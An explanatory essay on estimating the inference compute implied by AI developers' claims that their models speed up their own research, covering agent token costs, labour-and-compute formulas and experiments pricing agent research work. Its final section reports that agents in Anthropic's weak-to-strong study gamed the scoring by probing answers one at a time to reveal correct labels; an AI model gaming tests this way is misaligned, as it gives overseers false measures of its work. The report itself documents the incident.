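# How much inference compute a claimed AI research speedup would require

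## What a speedup claim says and what it costs to run AI agents

AI developers use their own models to help build the next ones. In 2026 both OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published figures on how much this speeds up their research. A speedup claim is a developer's statement that AI multiplies its research output or pace, or does a given share of the work. The AI's contribution comes from inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Inference takes chips, electricity and money, and outsiders can try to estimate how much of each.

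If a developer with 1,000 researchers says that AI has quadrupled its research output, the crudest reading is that its models now do the work of 3,000 more researchers. A compute check estimates how many copies of the models would have to run, and for how many hours a day, to do that work. It then compares the compute required with what the developer declares, or what outsiders can show it has, after allowing for the chips it needs to serve customers and train new models. The first step is to estimate the compute needed to run an AI agent.

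### How an agent uses compute

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Like any language model, it reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. A chatbot answering one question reads it once and writes a reply, whereas an agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and writes a short passage that ends in a command, for instance to open a file or run a test. The software adds the tool's result to the conversation, and the model rereads the whole conversation before writing the next command. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on making coding agents cheaper, traces their token consumption to both the number of model calls in this loop and the amount of earlier conversation that each call replays.

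An agent's total input grows faster than its conversation because the model receives the whole conversation again on every call. If every step adds k tokens, the model receives k tokens on the first call, 2k on the second and nk on the nth, for a total of k × n(n + 1)/2. With 40 steps of 1,500 tokens each, the conversation ends at 60,000 tokens, but the model has received 1.23 million, about 95% of which it had already received on an earlier call.

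Measurements of real agents support this picture. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models try to fix 500 real software bugs, with four attempts per model at each bug, and counted the tokens. A bug fix used an average of about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code with a chatbot, and most of the difference came from growing input. Newer models have replaced several of the eight, so the exact counts are dated, but the loop that produces them is the same.

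Providers reduce the cost of this rereading by caching. After a model processes text, the provider can store the intermediate results, reuse them on the next call, and bill the repeated text as cached input at a steep discount. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents repairing bugs that span several places in the code, cached text made up 96% of the input to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Caching reduces the price and computation per token but, as *FlowPlan* points out, doesn't change the number of tokens.

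The amount of work a chip does per token also varies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that a chip can process all the input tokens of a request in parallel but must generate the output one token at a time, consulting the stored context for each. Long contexts therefore add work at both stages. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate if they ran one large open model. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate about 20 billion a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which Epoch AI uses to represent agents, they could generate about 500 million a second, one-fortieth as many. The calculation assumes that the chips process each request's input in full, so caching would narrow the gap. Even so, the amount of text a developer's agents write is a poor guide to the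 chips needed to run them.

### The price of a session

Developers charge outside customers a list price for tokens, called the API price. An application programming interface (API) is the channel through which customers' software reaches the model. OpenAI calculates the charge by multiplying the number of tokens in each category (input, cached input and output) by that category's rate and adding the results, according to its help pages.

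Bai and colleagues' instructions to their agents include an invented but realistic example of a bug fix in a large codebase, which uses 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. The table shows the cost of that session at the current rates on Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, assuming 96% of the input comes from the cache.

| Type of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
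|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 50,000 | $8.00 | $0.40 |
| Cached input | 1,200,000 | $0.20 | $0.24 |
| Output | 18,500 | $40.00 | $0.74 |
| Total | 1,268,500 | | $1.38 |

Without caching, the same session would cost $10.74. The table leaves out the surcharge some providers add for writing to the cache, which would add about ten cents. Input makes up over 98% of the tokens, but output makes up more than half of the cost. By contrast, Bai and colleagues found that cached input accounted for both the most tokens and the largest share of the cost with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Discounts on cached input have grown since then. Anthropic now charges a fortieth of the fresh price for a cached token on Fable 5.2, whereas OpenAI charged a tenth for GPT-5 at the time of their experiments.

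Token use in one session is a poor guide to token use in the next. Bai and colleagues found that across four runs at the same bug, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases thirty times the lowest. Human working time was also a poor predictor of token use. Of the bugs that experts expected a programmer to fix within 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average bug in the group rated at over an hour. Speedup claims usually come in units of human work, and a compute check can convert those units into tokens only by using an average over many tasks.

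API price is nevertheless the usual unit for measuring a developer's use of its own models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, valuing tokens at the prices its customers pay. The unit is convenient because it combines differently priced tokens from different models into one sum, but the same work can have different prices. The session in the table would cost $1.62 on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, at the prices in TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, and $2.63 on the preceding flagship, at the prices on OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra*. A researcher who switched from the older model to the newer one and did the same work would thus appear to use almost 40% less AI. The same tokens can also differ fourfold in price depending on speed, since TrustList lists half the standard price for work that can wait in a batch and double for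 fast mode. The list price also includes any margin the developer earns over its running costs.

The other common unit is time. An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour, and eight of them make an agent-workday. The number of tokens in an agent-hour varies with the task. At 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept, a model needs about nine minutes to write the 18,500 tokens in the table. If it runs slow tests along the way, the session may last an hour and still cost about the same.

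Neither unit covers everything an AI-assisted laboratory runs. Research inference is the inference a developer uses for agents that do or assist its own research. Experiment compute is the compute used by the training runs and tests that those agents, or the human researchers, launch. An agent may use a dollar or two of tokens to set up a training run that then occupies thousands of dollars' worth of chips, and the price of the session includes only the tokens. Either kind of compute can also contribute to a speedup, which makes it harder to tell how much of it came from the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report on its researchers' use of agents, said that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August. It added that the company's available compute had also grown a good deal since 2025, so the agents may deserve only part of the credit.

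### Four forms of speedup claim

Developers describe acceleration in at least four ways, and some lead to a compute figure much more directly than others.

The most familiar claims give the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. This percentage doesn't show how much code was written in total, and 80% of a codebase that grows at its old pace takes far fewer tokens than 80% of one that grows several times faster. The finished lines are also a small part of what an agent reads and writes to produce them. A later Anthropic index comes closer to measuring labour, because it weights tasks by the human time they would take. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown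 AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The ratings behind the index come partly from Claude.

Other claims concern output per person. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. This kind of multiple does imply an amount of labour, but the amount is ambiguous. Fourfold output could mean the equivalent of the same staff working four times as fast (serial labour acceleration) or of a staff four times as large (parallel labour acceleration), and these may require different amounts of AI.

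Hours of agent work are the measure closest to compute, because multiplying them by an average price per agent-hour gives the inference bill. OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure doesn't measure what the agents achieved. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, an article on the technology site eWeek, interprets the 3.1 as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents and warns against treating it as the number of researchers they could replace. The bug-fixing experiments support that caution, because more tokens did not reliably bring more success and agents in the expensive runs kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Agent-hours can therefore rise without an increase in useful work.

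Claims about the overall pace of progress matter most to anyone worried about how fast AI is advancing, and they are the hardest to convert into compute. The best recent example comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR had no control group, and gains on well-defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Nor can we infer from the 1.9 figure how many agents were used. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind its usage figures, because research has many bottlenecks and the tasks that are hardest to automate come to dominate. A lab could therefore use agents very heavily and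 speed up only modestly.

A developer may publish several of these at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November sequel to its earlier report, lists agent usage under "inputs", and code changed and experiments run under "outputs". The distinction is useful for a compute check because an input such as agent-hours needs only a price, while an output such as code per person also needs an assumption about how much agent work produced it.

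### Why outsiders want a check

In a review of the evidence, METR (2026) considers it very difficult to run an accurate experiment comparing researchers' work with and without AI, which would be the obvious way to test a speedup claim. Benchmarks of AI research can't fully replace such an experiment, since most lack a good human baseline and many of their problems look little like frontier research. The remaining evidence is mostly developers' own figures. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says they cover most, but not all, of its agent use. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a partial exception, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, according to The Rundown AI.

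AI developers have reasons to overstate or understate these numbers. A company whose models speed up its own research can promise investors better products sooner with the same payroll. The sums at stake are large. The Rundown AI headlined its 20 November newsletter with Anthropic's stock-market listing, which it called the biggest ever. Companies may also exaggerate unintentionally. Anthropic cites METR's finding that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and it says the eightfold rise in its code per engineer since 2024 almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

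Developers may understate a speedup because fast acceleration invites regulation. OpenAI published its September figures the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, *Fortune*). If governments tied such rules to measured acceleration, reporting a low figure would delay them. The incentive to understate would be stronger under an agreed pause. Anthropic writes that the incentive to "defect quietly" would be enormous, because whoever continued while others stopped could take the lead. A developer that secretly continued would want to report less agent work than it was running.

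These motives do not show that any published figure is false. OpenAI's conduct in September fits the second motive poorly, since it disclosed heavy and growing use of agents and asked for more disclosure in the same document. It wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. It also promised to keep publishing even without a requirement, while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information".

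## From a speedup claim to a quantity of AI labour

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that staff with access to its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, felt about four times as productive, but it did not at first explain what it meant by productivity. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists four things the number could mean. They imply very different amounts of AI labour, so anyone estimating the compute required has to choose one of them first.

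### One number, four amounts of labour

Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year, 2 million hours in all, and reports a fourfold gain.

If the claimed speedup means parallel labour acceleration, the developer with AI gets as much done as it would with a staff of 4,000, who would work 8 million hours. The existing staff work 2 million of those hours, so agents would have to supply the equivalent of the other 6 million.

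If the claim means serial labour acceleration, matching the gain takes more labour, because 4,000 people don't finish a research programme four times as quickly as 1,000. Some steps have to wait for others, and people duplicate one another's work. Forecasters often represent this loss with an exponent called the parallel penalty. With a penalty of 0.7, n times as many workers go n^0.7 times as fast, so twice the staff work only 1.6 times as fast. To keep pace with staff who work four times as fast, the developer would need 4^(1/0.7), or 7.2, times its workforce. That comes to 14.5 million hours, 12.5 million of them from agents.

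Under Greenblatt's third reading, current work acceleration, the work the company did last week would have taken four times as long without AI. Agents again account for 6 million hours a year, but those hours may be worth less, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, reports that staff there have used AI to build a tool that charts the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Greenblatt's essay *My picture of the present in AI* likewise describes people at AI companies moving towards work where AI helps more. In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR asked about the value of what people produced as well as their speed, to try to separate the two.

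The remaining way to read a speedup claim is as the fraction of work that AI does. A developer could claim a fourfold gain if AI did three quarters of the work. If the total stayed at the staff's current 2 million hours, agents would do 1.5 million of them. If the staff still worked 2 million hours and that was now a quarter of the total, agents would do 6 million. A high fraction can also go with a small gain. On Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt guessed that engineers' productivity less than doubles even when AI writes 90% of the code, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

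| Reading of "fourfold" | Meaning | Labour from agents (million human-hours a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | As good as staff who work four times as fast | 12.5 |
| Parallel labour acceleration | As good as four times as many staff | 6 |
| Current work acceleration | Last week's work would have taken four times as long | 6 |
| Fraction of work done by AI | AI does three quarters of the work | 1.5 to 6 |

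Serial and parallel acceleration are the more useful measures for a compute check because they compare the whole company with and without AI. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog called the other two "relatively useless" because they don't account for how AI changes the work a company does. Even with an agreed definition, the size of the speedup is uncertain. Greenblatt's best guess for Anthropic in April was a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55, which corresponds to 1.9 times the workforce. For the developer in the example, that would mean about 1.7 million hours from agents, a seventh of what a true fourfold acceleration would take.

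### From labour to research progress

Extra labour doesn't speed up research in proportion, because researchers also need chips on which to test their ideas. Greenblatt combines the two inputs in a short formula:

research progress = (serial labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of its value without AI, so 1 means no change. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function. A 1% increase in labour raises progress by about 0.55%, however much labour there already is. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress.

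With experiment compute unchanged, a fourfold serial labour acceleration makes research go 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. AI progress as a whole speeds up less. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of that progress to research on better algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which extra labour doesn't accelerate. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

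Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labour, with compute's exponent making up the rest. Over that range, the same fourfold acceleration of labour makes research 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast. The formula describes the pace of research at a single moment, before ideas become harder to find, and Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

Opinions differ more about what it would take to double the overall pace of AI progress. Greenblatt's formula requires a serial labour acceleration of about 5.3. Greenblatt reports that the model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires about 8. Anthropic estimated that it would need roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would mean about 40 if its survey figure referred to serial acceleration. With a parallel penalty of 0.7, these accelerations correspond to 11,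 20 and 190 times the workforce. Two outsiders checking the same claim could therefore reach compute requirements that differ by a factor of 18, before accounting for prices.

### When compute is the bottleneck

A Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling. With enough labour, research could go a hundred times as fast on the same chips. Sceptics find this implausible because machine learning is an empirical field, and no number of brilliant researchers can learn the result of an experiment that nobody has the chips to run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this objection with a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

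research progress = [α × (experiment compute)^ρ + (1 − α) × (labour)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

α sets the relative weight of the two inputs, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and progress approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) times experiment compute. The table shows this ceiling for several values of ρ, with equal weights (α = 0.5) and experiment compute held at 1, along with the labour needed to double or quadruple research progress.

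| ρ | Maximum research speed | Labour to double progress | Labour to quadruple progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | No limit | 4 times | 16 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 4.2 times | 20 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 4.5 times | 27 times |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 5.2 times | 117 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 5.8 times | Impossible |
| −1 | 2 times | Impossible | Impossible |

The choice of ρ hardly matters for a claim that research has doubled in pace, unless the bottleneck is severe. Going from no ceiling to a ceiling of 4 raises the labour requirement by less than half. But the choice can determine whether a claim of fourfold progress is feasible. At ρ = −0.4, the developer would need 117 times its serial labour, or about 900 times its workforce after accounting for the parallel penalty. At ρ = −0.5, no quantity of inference would be enough.

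In that case a developer could still reach fourfold progress by running more experiments, since doubling experiment compute doubles the ceiling. An outsider checking the claim would then need to know whether experiment compute had grown, which they could not learn by counting only the chips running agents.

### Evidence on how far labour can replace compute

The early debate relied on estimates of ρ from other industries because there were no direct estimates for AI research. Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. Forethought puts the range of economic estimates at −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the pace of AI research at between 2 and 100 times today's.

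The note gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research. Studies of factories typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by factors of thousands. These studies count workers but don't measure what happens when workers become cleverer or think faster. Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have in abundance. An AI laboratory could reorganise by running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early, while a washing-machine factory has few similar options. The note's most likely range for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, based largely on judgement about what abundant researchers could do, including the view that a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible.

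Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first serious attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from AI companies' behaviour. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), equals 1 for Cobb-Douglas and is below 1 when a shortage of either input limits the gains from adding more of the other. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company should raise its compute per employee by σ%.

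Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the period, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy substitutes. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Such experiments became more expensive relative to staff as training runs grew, yet companies devoted a growing share of spending to them. The estimate dropped to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

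Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They also counted all employees because they couldn't separate researchers from other staff. They note in favour of the second version that adding training compute to the analysis shouldn't have changed the answer if the first version had been right. Forethought had already argued against the second version on the grounds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed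 down.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review, calls Whitfill and Wu's findings "inconclusive". It proposes an experiment in which developers give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. It also proposes a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

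Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the exponents from company accounts. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to the effect of a small increase in that input, so under Cobb-Douglas the labour exponent should equal labour's share of research spending. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. An exponent of one third would be near the bottom of Greenblatt's range and would raise the serial labour needed for a claim of doubled research progress from about 4 times to 8 times. But the 2024 estimate covers particular models rather than all research, and it predates heavy use of agents. They found no public data on the share of research budgets that now goes to inference.

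Researchers' expectations are compatible with either kind of model. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine each member of staff replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a person. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on additional chips. The researchers thought this 900-fold increase in cognitive labour might make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Both models give results within that range. Greenblatt's formula gives about 16 times, with the parallel penalty applied to the 30 copies but not to their speed, and a CES function with ρ = −0.4 gives about 3 times.

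Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said their company already had experiments waiting for chips. They expected larger gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. But some methods work only at large scale, so small experiments can't always replace large ones. The interviews took place in March 2024, before agents did much research. The interviewers recruited through their own contacts, who probably expected faster progress than most of the field, yet even they expected such a small gain from so much labour.

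### Working backwards to agent-hours

A compute check has to solve the formula for labour. With experiment compute fixed, multiplying research progress by G requires a serial labour acceleration of G^(1/a), where a is the labour exponent. Kwa calculated from Greenblatt's formula that doubling research progress requires an acceleration of about 3.5. The required acceleration is 2.7 if the labour exponent is 0.7, and 10 if it is 0.3.

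The parallel penalty then converts the increase in worker speed into an equivalent increase in the number of workers. At a penalty of 0.7, matching a serial acceleration of 3.5 requires about 6 times the workforce (3.5^(1/0.7)). At the same penalty, labour exponents from 0.7 to 0.3 give a range of about 4 to 27 times.

For 1,000 researchers working 2,000 hours a year, six times the workforce comes to about 12 million hours of labour. It is reasonable to assign all of these hours to agents, without subtracting the 2 million that the researchers work themselves, because people who each direct and check the work of six agents have little time for research of their own. If an agent does as much in an hour as a human researcher, the developer needs 12 million agent-hours a year, or about 1,400 agents running day and night.

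With fixed experiment compute, quadrupling research progress would take about 37 times the workforce, rather than the four times that a crude reading of the speedup claim suggests. A developer that claims a fourfold speedup is therefore implying either that it runs a very large amount of agent labour or that something besides labour has improved.

Growth in experiment compute is the most obvious candidate for explaining part of a speedup. Kwa writes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself would make research go about 1.6 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. If a developer's research pace doubled over a year in which its experiment compute tripled, a serial labour acceleration of only 1.4 would explain the rest. It therefore matters whether a claim compares research with and without AI on the same chips, or compares this year with last year.

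Agents can also leave less compute for experiments by running on chips that would otherwise be used for them. If the developer moved a fifth of the chips from experiments to agents, it would need a serial acceleration of 4.2 rather than 3.5 to double its research progress.

The parallel penalty is even less certain than the labour exponent. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, says that researchers have barely studied it. Two teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one, so extra researchers help only as long as someone can find different, useful things for them to do. Training runs contain steps that have to happen in order, and more chips can't shorten that sequence. Copies of one model also tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum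 mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

Other features of AI labour reduce the penalty for adding researchers. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can read one another's code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects that replacing people with agents could greatly increase the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, but not without limit. Because of that limit, a constant penalty is doubtful for very large workforces. A value of 0.7 may be a fair guess for 6 times the staff but far too optimistic for 27 times. Trammell proposes measuring the effect directly by giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

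### How much human work an agent-hour replaces

The figure of 12 million agent-hours assumes that an agent accomplishes as much in an hour as a researcher does. This simplifies the arithmetic, but the real ratio varies enormously from task to task.

The number of human hours an agent replaces per hour of its own work can be very high for software that is easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 agents would have an even chance of completing some software projects that would take a person years or decades, provided the work was easy to verify and needed few new ideas. An agent that finishes such a project in a week replaces hundreds of human hours with each of its own. Greenblatt expected the tasks that agents could complete nine times out of ten to be much shorter, more like hours or days.

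Failed attempts lower the ratio. An agent that takes as long as a person on each attempt and succeeds half the time uses two agent-hours for every human hour it replaces, not counting the time spent checking results. Cunningham and colleagues found that models generally beat people on optimisation problems when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but solved few complex debugging problems. They considered the results hard to place on a common scale, which an average ratio would require.

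*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can perform. Better technology increases the research work that each unit of compute can do and shrinks the human-only share. The remaining human-only share limits the speedup, however many agent-hours are available. If people had to do 30% of the work and nothing else could substitute for it, even unlimited AI labour could make the staff at most 3.3 times as fast, which is less than the 3.5 times needed to double research progress. The 12 million agent-hours would therefore not deliver the doubling.

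Making agents faster helps more than adding agents, because faster agents avoid the parallel penalty. If each agent works three times as fast as a researcher of equal skill, the requirement falls from 12 million agent-hours to about 2.5 million. This is lower than the 4 million that dividing by three would give, because the developer needs fewer agents working side by side and loses less to duplication and coordination. The benefit disappears whenever the agents have to wait for an experiment to finish.

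The ratio also changes with every new model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the effective number of AI researchers by multiplying inference compute by a measure of the model's capability, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Older estimates of how well more training can substitute for more inference imply that each extra point on the index increases the work done per unit of inference compute by 16% to 35%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By this calculation, the same amount of inference would supply between 11 and 120 times as much effective labour with the newer model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the underlying estimates are out of date and come from separate studies of different tasks. The tenfold range is little help in choosing a conversion rate, but it shows why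 a rate measured on one generation of models shouldn't be applied to the next.

### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the example of 1,000 researchers and changes one input at a time. The last two rows are illustrations, since nobody has measured how much human research work an agent-hour replaces on average.

| Change to the example | Agent-hours needed (millions a year) |
|---|---|
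| No change: research doubles, labour exponent 0.55, parallel penalty 0.7 | 12 |
| Research goes 1.5 times as fast | 6 |
| Research goes 4 times as fast | 73 |
| Labour exponent of 0.7 | 8 |
| Labour exponent of 0.3 | 54 |
| Parallel exponent of 1 (no loss from working side by side) | 7 |
| Parallel exponent of 0.5 | 25 |
| Experiment compute triples | 3 |
| A fifth of experiment compute goes to agents | 16 |
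| An agent-hour replaces three human hours | 4 |
| An agent-hour replaces 20 minutes of human work | 36 |

Varying the labour exponent across Greenblatt's range changes the required agent-hours almost sevenfold. This effect compounds with the parallel penalty, because the calculation raises the claimed speedup to the power of 1 divided by the product of the labour and parallel exponents. The requirement is about 200 million agent-hours with a labour exponent of 0.3 and a parallel exponent of 0.5, but about 5 million with a labour exponent of 0.7 and a parallel exponent of 1.

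For the same reason, uncertainty about the exponents matters more for bigger claims. At a parallel penalty of 0.7, lowering the labour exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the requirement for a 1.5-fold research speedup from about 5 million to 14 million agent-hours, a factor of three. For a fourfold speedup, it raises the requirement from 34 million to about 1.5 billion agent-hours, a factor of more than 40. A compute check is therefore most precise for modest claims. For larger claims, the low end of the range is the useful figure, because a developer that can't supply even 34 million agent-hours would have trouble attributing a fourfold speedup to agent labour alone.

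When a developer publishes its agent-hours, outsiders can skip the most uncertain steps in estimating how much inference compute it uses, though they still need the formula to judge what those hours achieved. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is about half the six agent-workdays in the example. If each agent-hour replaced one human hour, OpenAI's figure would correspond to research going about 1.5 times as fast as without AI, or 1.7 times if the researchers' own labour also counted in full.

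## Experiments: what a unit of AI research work has cost

Few experiments have recorded both what AI agents cost to run and what they achieved, and we need both to price their labour. In those experiments, an hour of running time cost between about $7 and $83. The results varied far more, from a method that easily beat two human researchers to papers that expert reviewers rejected outright.

### Agents and people on the same budget

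In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human given the same amount of money make the same improvement on an optimisation problem. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the human on larger ones. The agent's budget covers its tokens and the chips used in its experiments.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the record from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The contest suits the measure because progress has been steady. Since early 2025, no single contribution has cut the time by more than 8%, and each further 1% cut has taken roughly the same human effort.

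To estimate that effort, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their improvements, which together saved 9.8% of training time. They recalled about 140 hours of work, or 14 hours for each 1%, and said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR also had a language model judge the effort behind each contribution from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were lower than what the contributors remembered. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500. METR thinks this is probably too low, since it omits the published research behind some of the ideas and the time contributors spent discussing the contest. The estimate also omits chips, but people used few of them, and each interviewee had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

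Six models then tried to beat the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 H100 chips available for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0, because their apparent gains vanished when METR timed the results again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.5.

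If Opus 4.8's run used the full $10,000, its gain cost about $6,700 per 1%, more than twice what it cost humans. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

Experiments took up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs and tokens the rest, so a check that counted only the agents' tokens would have missed most of the cost. METR partly blames the high cost of experiments on its own set-up, which gave every agent constant access to 32 chips. It expects a more economical set-up to lower the cost without changing the horizon much. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them rearrangements of the same few settings. Human contributors mostly worked on a single chip, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

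The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work. If people can achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if the same gain costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR tested only agents working alone, but researchers at AI companies work alongside their agents, and the combination may achieve more than either would separately. People had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest, and METR concluded that autonomous agents had so far had minimal effect on its progress.

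Newer models do better at this kind of work. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents without internet access on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 performed far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

### An agent-hour for $22.50

Agents achieved much more per dollar in an Anthropic study from April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem was how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had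 learned from correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. They ran for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour, which Wen and colleagues round to $22. The money paid for API calls and for computing, which was used to train models, according to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Neither source says how much went to each. The training was cheap by an AI company's standards because the agents worked with small open models and each run took less than two hours.

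The two researchers would have cost about as much as the agents. If they worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. For similar money, the agents closed four times as much of the gap. We can't work out from this how many human hours an agent-hour replaces, because nobody knows how long the researchers would have needed to reach 0.97, or whether they could have. The researchers were tuning published methods to provide a baseline, whereas the agents started from the researchers' code and were free to invent new methods.

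The test was also easier than it looks from the final score, because the agents could submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring and adjust their methods to the test itself. Some cheated by changing their answer to one question at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. Anthropic says it disqualified the entries that exploited the set-up. Outside the original data, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding results worse.

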